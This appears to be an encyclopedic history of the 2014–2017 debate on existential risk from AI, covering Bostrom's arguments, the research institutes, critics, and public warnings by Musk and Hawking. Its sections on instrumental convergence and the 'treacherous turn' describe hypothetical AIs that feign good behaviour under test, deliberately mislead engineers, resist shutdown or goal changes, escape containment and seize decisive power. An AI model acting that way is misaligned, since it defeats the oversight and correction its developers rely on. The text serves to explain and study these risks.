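# The debate over existential risk from AI, 2014 to 2017

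## The debate, its terms and its participants at the start of 2014

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another outcome that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause such an outcome. At the start of 2014, only three small institutes worked on this risk. By the end of 2017, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned of it in public, the White House had addressed it in a report, and AI researchers were arguing openly about whether it deserved their time.

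The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard definition in 2002. Under that definition, a war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt, but a permanent worldwide tyranny would, even if nobody died when it took over. Bostrom thought scholars had neglected the subject, and in 2013 he pointed out that one large database of academic papers held 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction.

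Three more terms describe how capable a system is. Narrow AI performs one kind of task, such as recognising images or playing chess. Human-level AI could do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence would greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain of interest, including scientific creativity, strategic planning and social skill. Pueyo (2018) wrote in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that existing systems had narrow scopes, whereas a superintelligence would pursue virtually any goal more effectively than people can. A machine could meet any of these definitions without being conscious or hating anyone.

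People in the debate often failed to address each other's claims because they had different concepts in mind. For example, someone could say in 2014 that AI was nowhere near human level without contradicting someone who said that a superintelligence could end civilisation.

### What AI could do in 2014

Every working AI system in 2014 was narrow. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and IBM's Watson had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Phones could transcribe speech fairly well. Google's experimental cars drove themselves on carefully mapped roads, with a person ready to take the wheel. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in January 2014, had built a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from only the screen's pixels and the score, and outplayed a human expert at three of them. But DeepMind had to train a new network from scratch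 for each game. No program could write a page of connected prose, hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject, or reliably answer questions about everyday physical events that a small child would get right.

The excitement of the time came from deep learning, the method behind most AI progress since 2012. A deep network consists of many layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number upwards. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. During training, an algorithm compares the output with the right answer, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over millions of examples. Because nobody writes down rules for what a cat looks like, the method works on problems for which no one knows the rules,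 but its makers often cannot explain how a trained network reaches its answers.

Two events did most to change the mood. The first came in the autumn of 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. With five guesses per picture, their network missed the right category about 15% of the time. The runner-up missed it about 26% of the time, as had the previous year's winner. Neural networks were an old idea, and the Toronto group's advantage came largely from more data and fast graphics processors, both of which were going to get cheaper.

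In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Go has far too many possible positions for the brute-force search that worked in chess. In 2014 the best programs still needed a head start of several stones against professionals, and Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of those programs, guessed that an even match against a top player might be ten years off, but it came two years later. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on records of expert games and then had it play against itself. AlphaGo could only play Go, so its win was weak evidence that human-level AI was close, but it was better evidence that the people building such systems could badly misjudge how fast they would improve.

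### Warnings before 2014

The worry is about as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Alan Turing (1951) supposed that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He argued that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He did not say how or why they would do so.

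Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described how a machine could do harm without wanting anything. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began with a checkers program that could beat the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning. He took this as proof that machines can go beyond their designers. He warned that a machine may also act so quickly that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism no longer helps. Somebody who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may bankrupt the owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns war from a war game may win on points even though the nation does not survive. Wiener therefore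 advised people who start a machine they cannot interrupt to check first that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want.

Later researchers called this problem value alignment, meaning how to give an AI system objectives that match what people want. Wiener expected the human brain to stay ahead of machines at some level of thinking "for a long time at least". His warning depended only on a machine's speed and a badly chosen goal, not on superintelligence.

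The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes alongside Turing during the Second World War, considered what would happen once machines became more intelligent than people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

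People who quote the passage tend to stop there, as the filmmaker James Barrat observed in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good's sentence adds a condition, that the machine must be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Bostrom and others would call this the control problem, meaning how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. Good was an optimist in 1965. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which looked like a good guess half a century later. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, he wrote that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping a takeover by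 the machines.

Competition is also a theme of *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), the essay that brought the subject to a wide readership. Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the atomic scale). He wrote that robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines could copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once, and that small groups could build them with knowledge alone. He also repeated an argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec that in a completely free market, robot-run industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until human beings could not afford to live, even if no machine was hostile. Joy thought an intelligent robot possible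 by 2030, based on trends in computing power, though he admitted that when he designed software himself, he had never felt he was designing anything intelligent.

AI researchers as a profession took up the question only in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a year-long study of AI's social effects. A panel of leading researchers carried it out, as Horvitz and Selman (2009) described in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They worked in three groups, one on the near term, one on speculative long-term outcomes and one on law and ethics. They met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA.

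The panel was less alarmed than the parallel with 1975 suggested. Its members were on the whole sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems, and they suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, chaired the panel with Horvitz. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides of a later talk, he recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the members had found them too alarmist. He reported that five years on, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, and he gave as the main reason that machine perception had at last started to work. This suggests that they were responding to the advances in machine vision after 2012 rather than to any new argument about superintelligence.

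Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, described the panel as the root of that project, a long-running series of studies at Stanford University. The 25 participants whom AAAI listed in *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who became two of the best-known sceptics after 2014. Both had spent time on the subject before it was fashionable, so the accusation that sceptics never thought about it is wrong in their case.

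### The four institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the oldest of the institutes, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. He soon came to think that a superintelligence might be dangerous, and by 2005 the institute was working on that danger instead. From 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, a conference series that the investor Peter Thiel helped fund. It sold the conference and its own name in December 2012, and a month later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California. In 2014 its small staff mostly did mathematics. One paper that year used a theorem of formal logic to show how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate.

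The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had the academic standing that MIRI lacked. Bostrom founded it at the University of Oxford in November 2005, inside a new interdisciplinary school that the computing entrepreneur James Martin had endowed. Besides AI, FHI's philosophers and scientists wrote about pandemics, nanotechnology, human enhancement and why nobody has seen signs of alien life. In February 2014 the insurer Amlin agreed to fund a project with them on the risks of relying on faulty models. FHI researchers published two books on AI that year, Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which set the terms for much of the later debate. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

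The philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn provided the first funding. The centre covered extreme risks from technology in general. At the start of 2014 it was still raising funds and had produced little research of its own.

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the Boston area in March 2014, with the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the machine-learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI held meetings and published open letters but did little research itself. After Musk gave it $10 million in January 2015, it began making grants, and the first round put about $7 million into 37 projects.

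The four institutes shared a donor and, to a considerable extent, their arguments. When all of them warned of the same thing, an outsider therefore had reason to count the warning as closer to one opinion than to four independent ones.

### Who took part

Researchers at the institutes, chiefly Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their colleagues, developed the case for concern. Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates brought it to a mass audience. They were famous and had technical or scientific standing, but they had not done AI research. AI researchers were divided. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, shared the concern, as did Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Ng, Etzioni and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, thought the concern was premature at best.

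Other critics held that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from harm existing systems were already doing. Pueyo instead complained that writers on the subject treated a hostile superintelligence as a technical failure and never questioned the economic system in which companies were building AI. He argued that a machine perfectly aligned with the aims of profit-seeking firms could still be a disaster for most people.

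Press accounts of the period often confuse two open letters that FLI published in 2015, partly because Hawking and Musk signed both. The January letter called for research to make AI systems reliable and beneficial, and came with a list of research priorities. The July letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It concerned weapons that armies might have within years, not superintelligence.

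| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek warn about superintelligence in *The Independent* |
| July 2014 | Oxford University Press publishes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| October 2014 | Musk, speaking at MIT, compares building AI to "summoning the demon" |
| December 2014 | Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race |
| January 2015 | FLI holds a conference in Puerto Rico and publishes the open letter on research priorities |
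| July 2015 | FLI publishes the open letter on autonomous weapons |
| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others announce OpenAI, a non-profit AI laboratory |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in Seoul |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* |
| January 2017 | FLI holds a conference at Asilomar, which produces the 23 Asilomar AI Principles |
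| July 2017 | Musk urges US state governors to regulate AI before disaster strikes |
| December 2017 | DeepMind presents AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing itself |

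## What the research institutes argued

From July 2014, most of the institutes' public case could be found in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that people could one day build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and that without careful preparation the result might well be human extinction. His argument has five steps: superintelligent machines are possible; such a machine could have almost any goal; whatever its goal, it would probably have reasons to gather resources and resist interference; tests would not reliably reveal the danger; and the first superintelligence might become too powerful for anyone to stop.

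Bostrom's best-known example, from his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates these steps. In it, a superintelligence's only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. Bostrom did not expect anyone to build such a system. According to the *Paperclip maximizer* entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, paperclips suit the example because nobody has strong feelings about them, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Suppose a manufacturer puts an AI system in charge of its factory and tells it to make as many paperclips as possible.

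### Superintelligence is possible

Bostrom reasoned that because evolution had produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who can plan, should eventually be able to do the same, and much faster. He considered other routes to superintelligence, including genetic enhancement, computer emulations of human brains and brain-computer interfaces, but thought AI the most likely route.

He saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Unlike a brain, a program can copy itself, and its makers can edit it and add memory and processors. He borrowed a comparison from Yudkowsky to suggest that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

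Bostrom wrote that he placed little weight on the historical pattern of economic growth, and he did not base his argument on it. He reported an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in industrial society. By that estimate, another jump of the same size would have the economy doubling about every two weeks.

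A system of roughly human ability in the factory would behave like a keen manager. It might buy paperclips, earn money to buy more, or improve the production line. A superintelligent system could plan better than the company's owners, its competitors and the government.

### Intelligence does not settle goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a very intelligent machine could in principle still pursue a goal of little worth, such as making paperclips.

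Much of the argument depends on the definition of intelligence. Bostrom used an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain as other people do, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be an excellent planner, and therefore intelligent in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move anybody who fully grasped them, a machine might plan brilliantly without grasping them.

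Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal could exist both in theory and as physical machines.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a dangerous goal is possible, but gives no reason to expect one. Bostrom therefore also argued that a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, is easier to program than anything resembling human values. The paperclip system may understand that its owners wanted a profitable business, but its goal is still to make paperclips.

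### Different goals lead to the same subgoals

Bostrom doubted that a system with the goal of making paperclips would pursue it only inside the factory, where it would be harmless. His reason was the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some subgoals help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to adopt them. He credited the basic idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and listed five such subgoals, each with exceptions.

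| Subgoal | Why it helps to make paperclips | An exception that Bostrom allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | A system that is switched off makes no more paperclips | A copy or successor with the same goal would do as well |
| Keeping its final goal | If engineers change the goal to staples, there will be fewer paperclips | Adopting a new goal may win the trust of partners |
| Greater intelligence | Better plans produce more paperclips | Good advice from others may be cheaper |
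| Better technology | The same steel yields more paperclips | Development may cost more than it returns |
| More resources | Steel, energy and computers all raise output | Rivals may already hold everything within reach |

The institutes argued that an AI system could have reason to remove people even without any hostility toward them. People might switch the system off, and they are made of, and depend on, matter that it could use.

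Asking for fewer paperclips does not obviously help. If the owners ask for exactly 32, the system still cannot be completely certain, after making them, that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. It could check again, then build better instruments and check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking uses up nothing the system values, it never has a reason to stop. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, noted in *Superintelligence 12* that a system would have less reason to build a vast infrastructure if it cared only about the near future or if its goal took few resources to satisfy. The paperclip story therefore assumes an agent that keeps pursuing tiny improvements without regard to anything its goal leaves out.

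### Good behaviour while weak proves little

Bostrom thought that tests could mislead a manufacturer, which would presumably run them before giving the system any real power. He illustrated this with a story (one reprint is titled *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*). Driverless trucks and military drones cause a few fatal accidents. Engineers make them smarter and the accidents become rarer, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Eventually a team tests a much more general system in a sealed environment, where it cooperates well, but it turns on them after they let it out.

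Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for an AI system that behaves well while it is weak, then pursues a bad goal once it is too strong to be stopped. People would shut down or alter a weak system that misbehaved, so an intelligent system with a bad goal has the same reason to behave well at that stage as one with a good goal. In a factory, for example, both would stay within budget and obey the stop button.

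The turn need not be planned long in advance. Bostrom imagined a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years, the best way to do this is to be helpful and make money. Then the system becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Bostrom also suggested that a system might malfunction on purpose to teach its engineers a false and reassuring lesson, so that they trust its successor too much.

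If a treacherous system would also behave well, no amount of good behaviour can rule out treachery, and a believer in the argument could dismiss any reassuring test result. But the reasoning about incentives is sound, and people often deceive each other in this way. Useful evidence therefore has to come from something other than good behaviour, such as looking inside the system or catching a weaker one that tries to deceive and does it badly.

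### The first superintelligence might gain decisive power

A badly behaved machine would be a disaster for everyone only if nobody could stop it. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. He compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

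In a reading group discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later led alignment research at OpenAI, pointed out that even then the team would produce only $10 trillion a year, when the world produced about $80 trillion. Another participant objected that an AI could also steal resources. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the assets of a company that had grown so rich.

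Others cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred soldiers, as evidence that a small group with better technology can win. Smallpox and many local allies also helped them, though an AI might find allies too. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and unexpected jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without one. The last step therefore depends heavily on how fast AI could improve itself, which the first four steps leave open.

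If all five steps hold, the factory's AI system stops cooperating once nobody can switch it off, and turns the planet into paperclips and the machinery for making them. Bostrom concluded that this kind of outcome was a plausible default, but did not claim it was certain. A reader who finds each step plausible may still doubt that all five are true. In a 2024 retrospective in Quillette, a critic granted that doom seemed highly likely on Bostrom's premises but rejected them as anthropomorphic. Bostrom had begun his 2012 paper by warning against the same mistake.

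### Timelines, and what MIRI thought critics got wrong

None of these arguments depends on when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom wrote in the preface that he was not claiming a breakthrough was near. He thought superintelligence somewhat likely to arrive at some point in the century, and he made fun of people who gave more exact dates. Since the 1940s, he observed, forecasters had often placed human-level machines about twenty years ahead, and the expected date had slipped by a year every year. He also underestimated how fast some progress would come. Like Coulom, he thought Go programs might need about another decade to beat the world champion, a guess that AlphaGo proved wrong within 20 months.

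Many critics attacked a prediction anyway. In November 2014 the website Edge.org, where scientists and writers debate large questions, ran a conversation called "The Myth of AI". MIRI, the institute in Berkeley, answered with *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*.

The physicist Lee Smolin wrote that people worried about AI seemed to offer only an extrapolation from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. MIRI replied that it did not think AI progress was exponential in general, and that Bostrom and several MIRI staff expected human-level AI later than leading AI scientists did. They wanted work to begin early because they thought the work would take several decades.

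The psychologist Steven Pinker had asked why intelligent robots would want to depose their masters, since being smart is not the same as wanting something. MIRI welcomed this as an endorsement of the orthogonality thesis, but replied that a system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would do best by turning everything available into computers and removing anyone who might interfere.

MIRI's last correction was to the writer Kevin Kelly, who doubted that an AI would benefit from making itself impossible to alter. MIRI replied that preventing alteration, like self-improvement, helps an AI achieve almost any goal, so AIs in general should be expected to resist alteration, rather than this being one scary scenario among many.

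MIRI's reply clears up real confusions, including a common one about dates, but it is less careful than the work it defends. Bostrom had written that "many" agents would "likely" pursue the convergent subgoals, and had admitted that rivalry between powerful agents complicates this in ways nobody yet understood. MIRI, by contrast, argued that taking over the world is a really good idea for almost any goal a superhuman AI could have.

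Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, was more guarded a month later in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, written for the World Economic Forum. He repeated that the harm would be a side effect, not the result of malice, but added that these points alone did not establish a serious existential threat. He wrote that the technical problem might look easier after a few more decades of research, or that governments might cooperate as they did to protect the ozone layer.

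### How much was at stake

The institutes also had to explain why a speculative danger deserved money that could go to malaria or climate change. They answered with an expected-value argument, which multiplies the size of a loss by the change in its probability. In a 2013 example, Bostrom assumed that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, each living for a century, which makes 10 quadrillion future lives. If a project lowered the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one chance in 100 million, the expected gain would be 100 million lives.

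Nearly all of that comes from people who do not exist yet. For the roughly seven billion people alive in 2014, the same project would be worth about 70 lives.

Critics object that an argument like this can justify almost anything, because somebody can always describe a loss large enough to outweigh a small probability. Yudkowsky had named the problem himself in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, where he worried that it might affect an AI that calculated expected values. Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, claiming to have magical powers and promising to repay him tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The offer's expected value is 100 days, and Pascal, who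 can find no flaw in the calculation, hands over the wallet.

The natural reply is that the risk from AI is not tiny. The AI scientists in Bostrom's survey gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%. If the risk is that large, the case for reducing it hardly depends on distant generations, because lowering it by one percentage point would save an expected 70 million of the people alive in 2014. This is a good argument for humanity as a whole to act, but a weaker one for an individual donor, whose gift to MIRI might change the odds by an amount too small for anyone to estimate.

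Philosophers have not settled how to treat bets that offer a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Beckstead and Thomas found in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that accepting such bets leads to preferring any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, over any certain finite one, but that refusing them also has serious problems.

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad raised the more practical objection that estimates of the size of the future like Bostrom's are inflated, partly because they neglect the risks that accumulate over later centuries. If humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to last about 100 more centuries rather than ten million. At a billion lives per century, a project that seemed to be worth 100 million lives is then worth about 1,000. The argument from astronomical numbers of future lives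 therefore works only if humanity becomes very safe for a very long time after surviving AI.

### What the institutes proposed

Bostrom divided methods of controlling a superintelligence into two groups. The first, capability control, limits what a system can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet or by building an "oracle" that only answers questions. He thought such limits would help for a while but were unlikely to work permanently, because a system has to influence the world to be useful, and a clever one could manipulate the people guarding it.

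Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. Its effects could last, but the obvious methods go wrong. Stuart Armstrong of FHI warned that an AI told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Bostrom examined less direct methods, including having the machine work out what people value instead of specifying it in advance, but he did not claim that any were ready to use.

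Nick Bostrom proposed that governments and funders slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a principle he called differential technological development. In practice, that meant doing safety research before developing the capabilities that would need it. He also wanted AI projects to collaborate, so that none would cut corners to be first, and wanted developers to agree that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. In its reply to the Edge.org discussion, MIRI suggested that some of the most talented people working on climate change should move to AI safety, where only a handful of people were working.

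### Where the institutes differed

MIRI prioritised mathematical research over research on strategy. In an October 2013 conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-making organisation, a speaker for the institute said that some strategic facts would come from trying to build systems and not "from a philosopher's chair", and that technical problems attracted stronger thinkers, who could then turn to strategy. For example, MIRI's researchers asked how a program that rewrites itself could verify that the new version would keep the old goals, and how to design an agent that would not try to stop its operators from switching it off. These are the subgoals in Bostrom's table, stated as mathematical problems. The method assumed that somebody would design an advanced AI from clear principles, but deep learning does not work that way.

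MIRI was also the most pessimistic of the four. In 2014 it called the problem harder than managing climate change. Muehlhauser hoped the problem might turn out to be manageable, but MIRI became more pessimistic with time, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

CSER had a broader remit that included engineered diseases and environmental collapse, so someone who found the paperclip story far-fetched could still support most of its work. Some of its researchers came to focus less on single technologies and more on how a shock spreads through the systems that supply food and energy and maintain political order. A history of the field in *An Anthology of Global Risk* describes this turn to global systems as a third wave of existential risk studies.

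The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cared more about gaining allies than developing a theory. Its January 2015 letter was mild enough for both LeCun and Bostrom to sign, which made safety research respectable among people who built AI systems. But because the letter was so mild, its thousands of signatures are poor evidence of what the signatories thought about superintelligence.

### Brundage's review

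Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University and later a policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote one of the more careful assessments of Bostrom's book. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), he called it by far the best work on the subject to date. He thought Bostrom had refuted the "null hypothesis" that the future risks of AI can safely be ignored. Like MIRI, he complained that newspaper articles kept dismissing the worry by listing what AI could not yet do, when the concern was that safety might take decades to work out.

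Brundage was less convinced that one project could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world, and he set out three objections. Hanson argued that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so there is no single place at which to improve it. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that putting more effort into a technology makes it advance faster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that AI might reach a limit of complexity that also constrains human brains, so machines might end up about as clever as people but with quicker access to knowledge. Brundage did not think anyone could choose between these views and Bostrom's on the evidence, since researchers did not agree on what intelligence was.

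Brundage was most disappointed by Bostrom's closing chapters. The advice to speed up safe technologies and slow down dangerous ones was hard to object to, but Bostrom gave little guidance on how to do this or how to tell them apart. He also praised collaboration between AI projects without explaining how to get competing companies to invest in each other. Brundage doubted that the call to develop superintelligence for everyone's benefit added much to what scholars of technology had been urging for years. He pointed out that AI already affected billions of people every day, so there was a case for governing it more democratically whether or not a superintelligence ever arrived.

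## What Hawking, Musk, Gates and other famous figures said

Between May 2014 and March 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman said publicly that superintelligent machines could be dangerous, and newspapers around the world repeated their warnings. Most people who heard about the risk between 2014 and 2017 heard about it from someone other than Bostrom. Hawking, Musk and Gates spoke briefly, often in answer to a question, and left a lot out.

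| Date | Who and where | How bad | When | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, *The Independent* | Success in creating AI might be the last event in human history | No date, though "the coming decades" will bring far more than today's systems | More research |
| 17 June 2014 | Musk, CNBC | "Scary outcomes" | No claim | Be careful |
| 3 August 2014 | Musk, Twitter | Potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons | No claim | Be "super careful" |
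| 24 October 2014 | Musk, MIT | Probably the biggest existential threat | No claim | Perhaps national and international regulation |
| November 2014 | Musk, Edge.org | Something "seriously dangerous" | Five years, ten at most | No claim |
| 2 December 2014 | Hawking, BBC | Could end the human race | No claim | No claim |
| 28 January 2015 | Gates, Reddit | "Strong enough to be a concern" | A few decades after machines take over many jobs | No claim |
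| Early 2015 | Altman, his blog | Probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence | Probably decades, but hard to say whether ten years or a hundred | Government regulation and safety research |

### The article in *The Independent*

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek made the first statement in The Independent, timed to the release of *Transcendence*, an April 2014 film starring Johnny Depp as a scientist whose mind lives on in a computer. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history".

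They sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive. Armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, and AI might later bring great wealth and great disruption to the economy. For the longer term, they knew of no physical law that prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. Like Good, they reasoned that this could lead to an intelligence explosion. The resulting machines might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand.

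The article draws most of its force from comparing the arrival of AI to the arrival of aliens. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, people would not simply wait for it. Yet according to the article, hardly anyone outside four small non-profits was doing serious research on the arrival of AI, which was hard to dispute in 2014. But people would fear the aliens because nobody knows what aliens want, and the article never explains why a machine that people had built would want anything harmful. It leaves out Bostrom's account of goals and subgoals, which answers that question.

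### Musk and the near future

Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was vaguer at first. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and in the AI company Vicarious. In June 2014, as Weiss reported in *Elon Musk* (2014), he told CNBC that he had invested only to keep an eye on the field, not to make a profit. He brought up the *Terminator* films, and Fortune (2017) later quoted him as saying that people should "try to make sure the outcomes are good, not bad". When the interviewers asked which dangers he could do something about, he said he didn't know. One of them suggested escaping to Mars, and he replied that the AI would chase people there pretty quickly.

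In August 2014, Musk posted two tweets about AI on the same day, both reproduced in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014). One recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and compared AI with nuclear weapons. In the other, Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.

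Musk's best-known remark came in October 2014, when he took audience questions at a conference marking the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department, as Live Science's *Elon Musk* recorded. CSER, the Cambridge centre, quoted him at some length. He said that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was "probably" AI, and that he was increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight. He compared AI developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. The joke is about the man's overconfidence, but headlines made it sound like a claim that AI would be evil. Coverage also dropped his hedges. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had issued his warning "in no uncertain terms".

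Musk thought the danger was much closer than the others did. Earlier that month, according to Gènéthique, he had said that nobody realised how far and how fast AI had advanced. In November a comment of his appeared on Edge.org, alongside the conversation that MIRI answered, but soon disappeared. He wrote that there was a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most, and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast the field was moving. The ten years ended in November 2024 without an AI disaster remotely comparable to nuclear war, although "seriously dangerous" is vague enough that people could dispute whether he was wrong.

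Musk was just as alarmed in private. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages that became public largely through his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded. In February 2016 he wrote to colleagues there that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" might not pass 50% in two to three years but would likely pass 10%. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied the same morning that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that it was still doing "pretty badly with language". Over those three years DeepMind built AlphaZero but nothing close to human-level AI. That outcome fits Sutskever's view better, but it doesn't disprove a forecast of a little over 10%.

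These emails are evidence against the suspicion that Musk was exaggerating for publicity. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". But by then he was DeepMind's competitor, and his fear of what a superintelligence might do is hard to separate from his fear that somebody else would own it. At the trial in 2026 he testified that he had warned "anyone and everyone" about AI, including President Obama at a meeting in 2015. He recalled his brother telling him it was a buzzkill, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

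### Hawking and Gates

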